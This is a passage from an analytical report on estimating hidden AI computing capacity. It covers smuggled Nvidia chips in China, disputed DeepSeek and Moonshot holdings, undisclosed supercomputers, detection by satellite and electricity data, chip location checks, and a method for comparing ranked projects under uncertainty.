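| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, without a licence until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

The 50,000 Hoppers equal only about 24,500 H100e, half of what Wang's version implies. If the breakdown is right, chips smuggled or rented abroad would make up at most about a third of the total, since DeepSeek could have bought the rest legally.

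The figures of 2,048 and 50,000 chips can therefore both be correct. Training V3 would have used about 1% of the whole fleet's annual computing capacity. The other chips could have been used for failed experiments, training other models, serving users or the hedge fund's work. SemiAnalysis also thought the chips were spread over several locations, so even a correct total wouldn't show that DeepSeek had one AI supercomputer of that size.

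DeepSeek's published numbers describe particular runs, so adding them up would not give an inventory of its chips. A 2024 DeepSeek paper described a cluster of 10,000 A100s. In September 2025, the company reported in *Nature* that it had trained its reasoning model R1 on 512 H800s for about $294,000, and acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work. The $294,000 covered only the step that turned V3 into R1 and excluded the cost of training V3.

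In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US export controls. Nvidia replied that, as far as it knew, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report. Two months later, another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

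These accounts fit the wider evidence of smuggling, and officials may have intelligence that they can't publish. But the accounts come from unnamed people and don't establish how many chips DeepSeek had. At 2.5 H100e per chip, 2,000 Blackwells would add 5,000 H100e to the table's total, while 20,000 would nearly triple it. Until someone publishes purchase records or a reliable count, an estimate of DeepSeek's compute needs a range at least that wide.

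### Moonshot's disputed servers

The documents about Moonshot AI are more specific but concern far fewer chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company allegedly signed a deal in August 2026 for 32 Supermicro servers in Qingyang, in western China. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 B300s, or about 640 H100e.

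The alleged contract was worth 432 million yuan (about $65 million), or $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% above the American rate. Lingmeixin, the drone distributor that owned the servers, had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy them, and offered the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The documents don't show how the liquor seller that supplied the servers obtained them.

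Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have removed the name to hide a real customer or to correct a false entry. A borrower could have falsely named a famous company as its tenant to get a loan, though a bank lending about $30 million had good reason to check. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

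Even if the filings are accurate, they don't support the White House's accusation that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned Nvidia chips. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described K3 as already attracting attention in late July, before the alleged August deal. If Moonshot used banned chips to train K3, it must have got them some other way.

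Moonshot may be renting chips abroad. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company abandoned a deal for Blackwells in Indonesia after the US announced its November rule on remote access. At about $80,000 per chip, the price in Tencent's Japanese contract, $150 million would have paid for about 1,900 chips, or 4,700 H100e, which is seven times the alleged capacity in Qingyang. The deal suggests that Moonshot wanted thousands of chips, but it doesn't show how many the company already had.

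### The machines missing from the TOP500

Governments also hide computers. China has hidden its largest scientific machines, though outsiders later learned some details about them. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard set of 64-bit calculations. Owners run the test themselves and choose whether to submit the result. China had nearly 230 machines on the list in November 2019 but only 63 five years later, mostly because its older machines dropped off and it stopped submitting new ones.

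The most important omissions from the TOP500 list began before China stopped submitting machines altogether in 2022. In October 2021 The Next Platform, a specialist news site, reported that China had two exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight in Qingdao and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. An exascale machine can perform at least 10^18 operations a second. OceanLight had reportedly reached 1.05 exaflops on the TOP500's test in March 2021. The first exascale machine on the list, Frontier in Tennessee, didn't appear until May 2022.

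Scientists who used OceanLight soon confirmed much of the story. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a "new Sunway supercomputer". Their paper reported using about 42 million processor cores and reaching 4.4 exaflops with mixed number formats. Other papers described the processor, so outsiders could estimate the machine's total speed by multiplying the processor's speed by the number of processors.

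The early reports were right that the machines existed and roughly right about their size. They put OceanLight's peak at about 1.3 exaflops, while the later papers implied about 1.5. They seem to have been further off for Tianhe-3, which The Next Platform first put at about 1.3 exaflops and later at about 2. A third exascale machine that outsiders had expected from Sugon appears to have stalled after the US restricted the company's access to American technology in 2019.

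Neither machine adds much to China's AI compute. OceanLight reached 4.4 exaflops, which equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 4,400 H100s, or roughly 5% of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Scientists have trained large experimental AI models on OceanLight, but its designers built it mainly for simulations that need 64-bit precision.

AI companies may be able to keep their hardware secret for longer than the Sunway scientists did. Researchers on a government machine often want to publish, and a good paper has to describe the hardware. A company can release a successful model without saying where it was trained. Information about the hardware is then more likely to come from the company's suppliers, lenders and former employees, as the Moonshot documents did.

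### Classified American systems

The United States also has computers that it doesn't list, but it sometimes publishes the specifications of a machine whose work is secret. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons, but it took first place in the TOP500 in November 2024, with 1.74 exaflops. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so its AI capacity is around 44,000 H100e. That is much more than OceanLight has, but about 3% of Colossus 2's estimated capacity in late November 2026.

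Intelligence agencies publish far less. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, with a reported power supply of 65 MW. If the NSA filled the building with Nvidia's B200s and B300s and cooled them as efficiently as the largest cloud companies do, it could have about 64,000 H100e. The real figure is probably much lower, because the agency built the site in the early 2010s largely to store and process data.

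In 2021 the NSA also gave Hewlett Packard Enterprise a ten-year contract worth $2 billion for high-performance computing. Even if the whole sum were spent on AI chips at $31,000 each, it would buy only about 65,000. Neither limit covers the agency's other sites or contracts, so the two can't be combined into an estimate of all classified compute. But they suggest that the publicly known facilities are small compared with the largest commercial ones.

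Cloud companies may add much more classified capacity. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. If the 1.3 GW refers to IT power and the chips are as efficient as those at Amazon's New Carlisle site, the project would provide about 1 million H100 equivalents. Only part of that capacity would be classified, because the plan also covers Amazon's ordinary government cloud.

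Sales-based estimates of total US compute should include most classified AI chips, though analysts may have attributed some to a cloud company. The sales figures would omit only chips that an agency designed and had made for itself.

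## Whether smuggled chips could form one large hidden supercomputer

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly as much as xAI was using then. But xAI's chips were at a few sites in Memphis, while the smuggled chips arrived through many separate deals. To form one AI supercomputer, they would have to reach a single owner, be connected in one network, and be housed in a building with enough power and cooling. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips is plausible, but one of 500,000 is close to impossible.

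### How concentrated the chips are

Most reported sales are small. Press accounts that Epoch AI collected describe sellers who moved dozens of chips a month and one who took orders for 200 or 300 at a time. CNAS found that sellers' online listings for complete servers offered about 1,200 chips on average, and those for loose cards offered about 400. At the upper end, a Chinese electrical appliance company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million.

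Excluding the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the median case in Epoch AI's database involves about 1,900 chips and the largest involves 10,000. These figures may overstate what one buyer received, since a smuggler can have several customers. A buyer who wanted 100,000 chips would need 400 orders of 250 chips, or about 42 orders the size of the appliance company's.

A big company might avoid the open market, though. If everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro went to one customer, that customer could have about 80,000 chips, but prosecutors describe a network of brokers, which suggests several buyers. Epoch AI also assumes in its model that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through visible sellers. If a single company had arranged all those imports, it would have about 84,000 chips. Both scenarios are extreme, so roughly 80,000 is a reasonable upper limit for one owner using one route.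 Most smuggled chips are probably in clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand, with perhaps a handful of holdings above 10,000.

The supply of recent chips is smaller still. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about half of them Blackwells, so the whole country would have had about 140,000 smuggled Blackwells by the end of that year. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would take more than 70% of them. The estimates stop there, and a buyer could have added more since.

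### Turning deliveries into one machine

The eight chips in a standard server come connected to each other. To join hundreds of servers into one machine, the owner also needs switches, optical cables and engineers who can make them work together. Loose cards are less useful because they usually lack the fast direct links between chips that a server has.

Mixing chip models wastes some computing power. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish its share of a step before the next step starts, so a B200 would spend much of its time waiting for an A100. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they then have to account for differences in memory as well as speed. An owner with several chip models would probably do better to run each as a separate cluster.

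Smuggled servers are also hard to repair. Their owners can't easily ask Nvidia or the server maker for help, so they need spare parts and an independent repairer. If 5% of chips failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 would need 500 replacements a year, about two ordinary black-market orders. A cluster of 100,000 would need 5,000, more than in all but the largest reported deals.

These problems matter much less for serving users. Each small cluster can run its own copy of a finished model, so scattered chips can do nearly as much of this work as chips in one place.

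### What satellites would show

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists a power rating of about 14.3 kW for a standard Nvidia server with eight B200s, or 1.8 kW per chip. Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment raises that to about 2 kW of IT power per chip. The table multiplies this by a peak PUE of 1.4 to get power for the whole facility. Its last column assumes chillers like the 119 at Colossus 2 in August 2025, which together could remove about 200 MW of heat.

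| B200s | H100e | Share of median smuggled stock | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 4% | 20 | 29 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 38% | 204 | 285 | 120 |
| 500,000 | 1,250,000 | 190% | 1,020 | 1,430 | 600 |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. By that standard, even a data centre with only 10,000 B200s would be visible, but analysts might not recognise it as an AI cluster. One cooling tower like those at Google's Omaha site could handle all its heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The number is probably much higher now.

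A site with 100,000 B200s would stand out as a large data centre because it would need nearly as much IT power as the VNET campus in Ulanqab, one of the biggest AI sites that analysts have found in China. But analysts could mistake its chips for Huawei chips and estimate its compute at less than half the true figure.

A site with 500,000 B200s would be comparable only to the largest American sites. Epoch AI argues that sites of this size are hard to conceal because their chillers are so large. The sites it tracked in 2025 took one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power, so analysts would have many chances to photograph a new one. Epoch AI also estimates that such sites cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Builders, equipment suppliers and the grid operator would all know about such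 a project.

The chips would be at least as hard to get. At the average price of $42,000 implied by the Financial Times' reporting, 500,000 chips would cost $21 billion. The newspaper found about $1 billion of sales in roughly three months, so at that rate the buyer would have to buy everything on the market for about five years.

Epoch AI's argument doesn't rule out smuggled chips in buildings that analysts already know about, such as those at Ulanqab. Limited supply is the better reason to doubt that B200s fill that campus. Filling it would have taken about 108,000 of them, more than three quarters of the estimated stock of smuggled Blackwells. A few thousand smuggled chips in one of its halls is much more plausible, and wouldn't noticeably change the site's power use.

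Searches are also incomplete. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's major data centre hubs but examined only several of the leading candidates in depth. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites first, so the missing sites are probably small. Together, though, they could hold far more chips than smugglers have delivered.

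Some researchers have considered underground and underwater sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for finding underground construction might not tell a data centre from other kinds of construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether underwater data centres could be large enough to train frontier models.

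### Training across several sites

Scattered clusters might still be able to train one model together. The chips training a model are usually in one building because they exchange updates after every batch of data. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own full copy of the model for several steps before exchanging updates with the other groups. The groups communicate less often, so they can use slower connections.

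Parshall used a simulator to estimate how much extra compute it takes to split a training run across islands. Splitting the run hardly increased the total compute required, except when there were many islands with little memory and slow connections. Every island has to hold the whole model, so if an island has too little memory, the developer must train a smaller model on more data, which takes more compute to reach the same performance.

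The simulation is useful evidence, but nobody knows the exact overhead at the scale of today's leading models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses, so training across sites works for companies whose sites are large and well equipped. A group of buyers with different chips and poor connections would find it harder.

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform a training run of 10^27 operations in two years, assuming they never stopped. If the chips reached only 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would take about 40,000. Either number is a small part of the smuggled stock, at 3% or 6% of the median. But two years is a long time to spend on one model, because a rival who starts later can use better hardware and methods and finish first. Parshall gives a formula for the longest run worth starting:

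Longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. Parshall's two years come from a scenario in which a treaty has slowed progress. At today's rates, hardware gives 1.37 times as much performance per dollar each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. The logarithms of those two numbers add up to 1.41, which gives a limit of about eight and a half months before counting the growth in spending.

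Finishing 10^27 operations that quickly would take about 57,000 to 114,000 H100e, or 9–17% of the median estimate of the smuggled stock. That is 23,000 to 46,000 B200s, or ten to twenty of the appliance company's orders. Several owners would probably have to cooperate.

A run of 10^26 operations would need a tenth as many chips, between 2,300 and 4,600 B200s. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year. A buyer could therefore match the computing power behind those training runs with one very large black-market order, without building a giant supercomputer, though its models might not be as good. The buyer would also need other chips for experiments.

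### Audits, location checks and exporters' reports

Inspectors can also check the chips themselves instead of the building. By reading serial numbers from working hardware, they can tell which chips are in a room that day, but not where those chips will be a month later. The appliance company's order of 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to make sure the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI lists those chips in its smuggling database. Nvidia also relied on visits in its audit of Megaspeed, its best-known attempt to track chips in Southeast Asia, and at first it could not account for 50,000 chips.

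CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip isn't in China. For example, a trusted server at a known place could send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a message from a server in Singapore reaches the chip and the reply returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

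A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy. A missing reply is ambiguous too, since the chip could be broken, switched off or in storage. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it can't detect a remote customer.

Location checks could still improve the estimates of smuggling. Suppose exporters sent 100,000 chips that support these checks to Malaysia, and owners proved the location of 97,000. If the software was sound, at most 3,000 could have gone to China. For new exports, analysts could then use this measured upper limit in their models instead of a guessed detection rate.

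Nvidia already sells a related tool called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to use it, so it is least likely to cover those with smuggled chips.

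CNAS proposed that companies notify the US government when they export controlled chips, send them on to another country or transfer their ownership. These reports would show investigators who last held a chip lawfully and where to begin. But they would be only as accurate as what buyers told the exporters, and Company-1 allegedly ordered its servers as if they were for its own use.

### The Chip Security Act

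Congress was close to making some of these checks compulsory in December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, was one of three chip measures under discussion for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for such measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text five days later.

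That text takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and would ban exports of Blackwells to China for 18 months. They expected a House vote as early as that week, so the measures were not yet law on 9 December.

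The version of the Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 doesn't require location checks on every chip. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters might instead have to use on-site audits or legal attestations. The estimate allows for ten extra government employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That is a small staff for checking exports that could reach millions of chips a year.

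*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee's version for slow deadlines and weak audits. The Commerce Department would have a year to introduce the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the final law keeps the longer deadline, the checks might not begin until about December 2027. The committee's version also calls for "periodic" audits but does not require any at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about notice seems right, because a surprise visit gives better evidence of where chips are normally kept.

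Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. The department could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but the bill wouldn't require it to. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, and a register would probably improve estimates of national capacity more than any other part of the bill.

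In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Even if Nvidia can meet the requirements, the Act covers future exports, so it would do little to locate chips that smugglers have already delivered.

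### Searching for undeclared sites

Researchers studying how to find hidden data centres often imagine an international agreement that limits AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three tasks under such an agreement: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become infeasible. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

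Ownership data have a large gap. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to named companies and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million, five times the median estimate for smuggling, belonged to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. That remainder could include many hidden clusters, but an unidentified owner isn't necessarily hiding anything.

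*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so supplier records could show that someone had equipped a large one. An inspection could then establish what was inside.

Parshall proposes looking for much smaller sites in electricity data. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes, and they run day and night, while most businesses use far less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had the nearly constant demand of an AI cluster.

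There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility located many of the thefts by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the amount on customers' meters, and eventually reduced them by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The appliance company's 2,400 H100s would use about 4 MW, which is at least a hundred times as much as one of those sites but below the level at which satellite detection is reliable.

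Electricity data can show that a building's demand resembles that of an AI cluster, but an inspector would still have to confirm what was using the power. The method works less well when the chips share a meter with a large factory. Parshall thinks the number of inspections needed in many such cases would be similar to the roughly 30,000 that US workplace safety inspectors do each year. The study leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

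All of Parshall's estimates are for the United States. A similar search in China would need detailed data from Chinese utilities, which foreign analysts don't have. Chinese authorities could probably find most clusters of a few thousand chips, but they have little reason to help the United States enforce its export controls.

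## How to compare two projects when some capacity is unseen

Analysts can compare two projects, whether they are single AI supercomputers, companies or countries, by working out how much hidden computing power the lower-ranked one would need to overtake the higher-ranked one. We call this the reversal amount. If it is far more than the lower-ranked project could be hiding, the ranking holds even when both totals are uncertain.

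### The procedure

1. Convert both projects to the same unit, date and operating status.
2. Write down what analysts have observed at each project, with its interval.
3. List each hidden source separately, for both projects. Smuggled chips, rented chips and undisclosed sites need their own lines because the evidence for each is different.
4. Remove chips that appear on two lines, or that the other project's total already includes.
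5. Calculate the reversal amount.
6. Estimate the chance that the lower-ranked project is hiding that much. The chance that so many hidden chips exist somewhere in the country is usually much larger.

The reversal amount is a subtraction:

Reversal amount = leader's observed figure + leader's hidden capacity − other project's observed figure

Which of two projects ranks higher can depend on the unit. In Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking by IT power, Amazon's New Carlisle site was ahead of Colossus 2, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW. In H100 equivalents, Colossus 2 was ahead by 36%.

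Operating status is easier to get wrong, because published tables can mix running chips with chips still in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out AI chips, owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 550,000 for xAI. The CoreWeave figure includes about 79,000 chips waiting for a data centre to be ready, while the xAI figure mostly reflects capacity already running in Memphis. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e installed, so its lead in working chips was 231,000 H100e instead of 302,000. xAI reportedly also had about 12,000 chips in Atlanta, which would close about 5% of the gap if they were H100s.

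The estimated ranges for two projects can overlap even when it is clear which project is larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that the intervals for two companies can share the same error. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 17%. A has 2.0 to 2.8 million chips and B has 1.7 to 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever the total is. An analyst should therefore estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two projects instead of comparing their separate ranges.

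Each hidden chip narrows the gap between two projects by two chips if analysts had counted it in the leader's total. Suppose analysts estimate that project A uses 500,000 H100e and project B uses 300,000. B would normally need another 200,000 to match A. But if B has been secretly renting chips that analysts credited to A, it needs only 100,000, because moving them from A's total to B's leaves both at 400,000. Smuggled chips probably don't have this effect when the leader is one of the largest American companies. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's sales figures for those companies are right, and that most smuggled chips went through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

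The following three comparisons illustrate the procedure. Their probabilities depend on simple curves fitted to published estimates, so the exact percentages matter less than whether a reversal is likely, unlikely or close to impossible.

### Illustration: Colossus 2 and Horinger

In August 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1,112,000 H100e and Huawei's Horinger campus had about 81,000. Horinger would therefore have needed about 1.03 million H100e of unseen capacity to match Colossus 2. Chips rented abroad don't count toward the capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia, so smuggled chips are the main hidden source to consider.

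To find out whether there are enough of them, we can fit a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The width of the interval gives the curve a standard deviation of 0.52 on the logarithmic scale. The distance from the median to any larger amount is then:

Standard deviations above the median = ln(amount needed ÷ 660,000) ÷ 0.52

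A total of 1.03 million is 0.86 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 20% of the curve lies beyond that point. But that 20% is the chance that all the smuggled chips in China together exceed the gap. If only half of them were at Horinger, the national total would have to be above 2.06 million, and the chance of that is about 1.4%. If a tenth were there, the total would have to be above 10.3 million, and the chance is practically zero.

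The smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, but the site figures are for August 2026. Suppose smuggling continued at its estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, and each chip took four months to start running. The chips running in August would then include about 160,000 H100e smuggled in early 2026. By late November, that addition would have grown to 280,000, but Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000, which increased the gap to 1.39 million.

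| Share of smuggled chips at Horinger | August gap, smuggling to end of 2025 | August gap, smuggling to April 2026 | November gap, smuggling to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| Half | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| A tenth | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Matching the dates changes the percentages but not the conclusion. The share of chips at a single site matters far more than the dates, and most smuggled chips are probably in clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand.

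Horinger's limited cooling makes it even less likely to overtake Colossus 2 than the table suggests. Even if its four finished buildings held as many of Colossus 2's Nvidia chips as their cooling could support, they would have only about 336,000 H100e, 776,000 fewer than Colossus 2. To overtake Colossus 2, Horinger would need more than three times the cooling that Epoch AI estimates it has, as well as a huge supply of smuggled chips.

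The same doubts should apply to Colossus 2. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of Horinger's racks are in use but counts every chip that SpaceX disclosed in Memphis. If only 76% of the Memphis chips were running, Colossus 2 would have about 845,000 H100e and the reversal amount would fall to 764,000. There is a 39% chance that China's smuggled chips exceed that amount, but Horinger still couldn't cool that many. Colossus 2 probably didn't have many undisclosed chips either, since its coolers could barely support the disclosed ones.

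### Illustration: China and the largest American owners

Hidden chips matter much more in national totals, which count them whichever building they are in. Epoch AI writes that its median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total compute, which means they would add about half to China's other holdings. The low end of the interval would add about a quarter, and the high end would more than double those holdings.

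Those fractions depend on what counts as "everything else". In early April 2026, Epoch AI put it at just over 1 million H100e, counting only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's estimates for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips add up to more, 1.36 million, because they include chips from smaller Chinese designers. The median adds 63% to the lower figure and 48% to the higher one.

The table uses both figures, with the lower one set at 1.05 million. The American holdings are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The chances come from the same lognormal curve, with all the other figures assumed to be exact.

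| Company | H100e owned | Hidden chips China needs, from 1.05 million | Chance | Hidden chips China needs, from 1.36 million | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 3.95 million | under 0.1% | 3.64 million | under 0.1% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 2.4 million | 0.6% | 2.1 million | 1.3% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 1.45 million | 6% | 1.14 million | 15% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 1.2 million | 12% | 0.89 million | 28% |
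| Oracle | just over 1 million | close to zero | over 99% | none | already ahead |

Counting smuggled chips therefore probably puts China ahead of Oracle, but not Meta. Even without them, Chinese firms together owned more than CoreWeave or xAI. At the top of the smuggling interval, China would have 2.65 to 2.96 million H100e, enough to pass Meta and Amazon but not Microsoft. The table supports Epoch AI's judgment that smuggling was unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. These comparisons count all Chinese firms together, so they don't mean that any one of them owned as much as Oracle.

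The American figures could also be wrong. Epoch AI once overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 capacity by about 730,000 H100e, half of what China would need to pass Amazon in the table's first case. An error that large in Meta's figure could change China's position even if the smuggling estimate stayed the same.

ChinaTalk's national total of 2.8 million H100e isn't directly comparable with this ranking, because the ranking counts chips by owner and the total includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad. Chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle, for example, are already in Oracle's row. Using the full total would move China past Meta and Amazon.

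Customs records provide a rough check. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. Adding ChinaTalk's 1.36 million to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives about 2 million, which is also 10% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the customs data continue into 2026.

A newer claim suggests a higher smuggling figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data they cite. The claim has to be converted before it can go in the table, and the answer depends on the chip and the kind of power:

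- If 1.5 GW is IT power and the chips are all B200s, they provide about 1.8 million H100e.
- If it is IT power and they are all H100s, they provide about 1 million.
- If it is total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 and they are all H100s, they provide about 730,000.

The lowest of these is close to Epoch AI's median, while the highest is above Epoch AI's interval and would put China ahead of Amazon. If the figure includes chips delivered in 2026, it also isn't comparable with ownership figures from the end of 2025.

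### Illustration: Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu

The order of the largest Chinese sites is much less certain. Epoch AI puts the VNET campus at Ulanqab at 108,000 H100e, which is 27,000 more than Horinger. About 10,800 smuggled B200s at Horinger would close that gap. They would need about 23 MW, which is less than the roughly 54 MW of unused capacity in Horinger's three operating buildings.

If the smuggled chips replaced Huawei chips instead of filling empty racks, closing the gap would take more of them. Swapping one megawatt of Huawei chips for B200s adds a net 700 H100e or so, because the site loses the old chips' computing power. Horinger would then need about 18,000 B200s, or 13% of the smuggled Blackwells that Epoch AI's median estimate implies for the end of 2025. Huawei is also an unlikely buyer, since it designs its own AI chips and wants to show that they work.

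Ordinary differences in method could have the same effect without any smuggling. Epoch AI reduces Horinger's capacity to 76% because of empty racks, but its page on Ulanqab doesn't mention a similar reduction. If Ulanqab's figure assumes full racks, treating both sites the same way makes them almost equal.

| Assumption | Horinger (H100e) | Ulanqab (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | 81,000 | 108,000 |
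| 76% of racks in use at both sites | 81,000 | 82,000 |
| All racks in use at both sites | 107,000 | 108,000 |
| Horinger's Building 2 opens, as forecast for December 2026 | 104,000 | 108,000 |
| Building 2 opens, and so does Ulanqab's Building 9 | 104,000 | 155,000 |
| 11,000 smuggled B200s in Horinger's empty racks | 108,500 | 108,000 |

Building 9 shows why dates matter. In May 2026 it had all its chillers but no finished roof, and at the pace of earlier buildings it would open by the end of the year. Epoch AI forecasts that five more buildings will add 233,000 H100e to the campus, an average of about 47,000 each. The latest detailed images that Epoch AI lists are from May for Ulanqab and August for Horinger. A building that opened between images could change the gap more than a very large black-market order.

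Even with no hidden chips, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that Horinger is already larger than Ulanqab. This assumes that the two estimates are equally uncertain and that their errors are independent. If half of the variation in the two estimates comes from shared errors, such as a wrong figure for the performance of Huawei's 910C, the chance falls to about one in four. Once Horinger's Building 2 opens, the chance will be close to one in two until Ulanqab expands too.

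Cottier and Bye think Huawei's Wuhu campus probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger, so its rank is equally uncertain. Alibaba's Zhangbei site may be a fourth contender. A table of site timelines that Epoch AI apparently compiled around June 2026 lists it at 130,000 H100e, more than Ulanqab. Cottier and Bye didn't name Zhangbei among the sites likely to match Horinger, so either they hadn't examined it in depth or Epoch AI had lowered its estimate. We can say that these sites are among China's largest for AI, but we can't rank them with certainty.

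### Four ways to report unseen capacity

Analysts who know that some chips are missing can ignore them, add a fixed percentage, report the worst case or give a range of probabilities. The table applies each practice to comparisons from the illustrations. The fixed percentage is 50%, added to Chinese figures only, and the worst case is the top of Epoch AI's interval, 1.6 million H100e.

| Practice | Colossus 2 and Horinger | China and Meta | Horinger and Ulanqab |
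|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unseen chips | Colossus 2 ahead | Meta ahead | Ulanqab ahead by 27,000 |
| Add 50% | Colossus 2 ahead | Meta ahead | Ulanqab ahead by 40,000 |
| Worst case | Horinger ahead | China ahead | Whichever site gets the chips |
| Probability range | Colossus 2 ahead, almost certainly | Meta ahead, 72–88% | Ulanqab ahead, about 70–75% |

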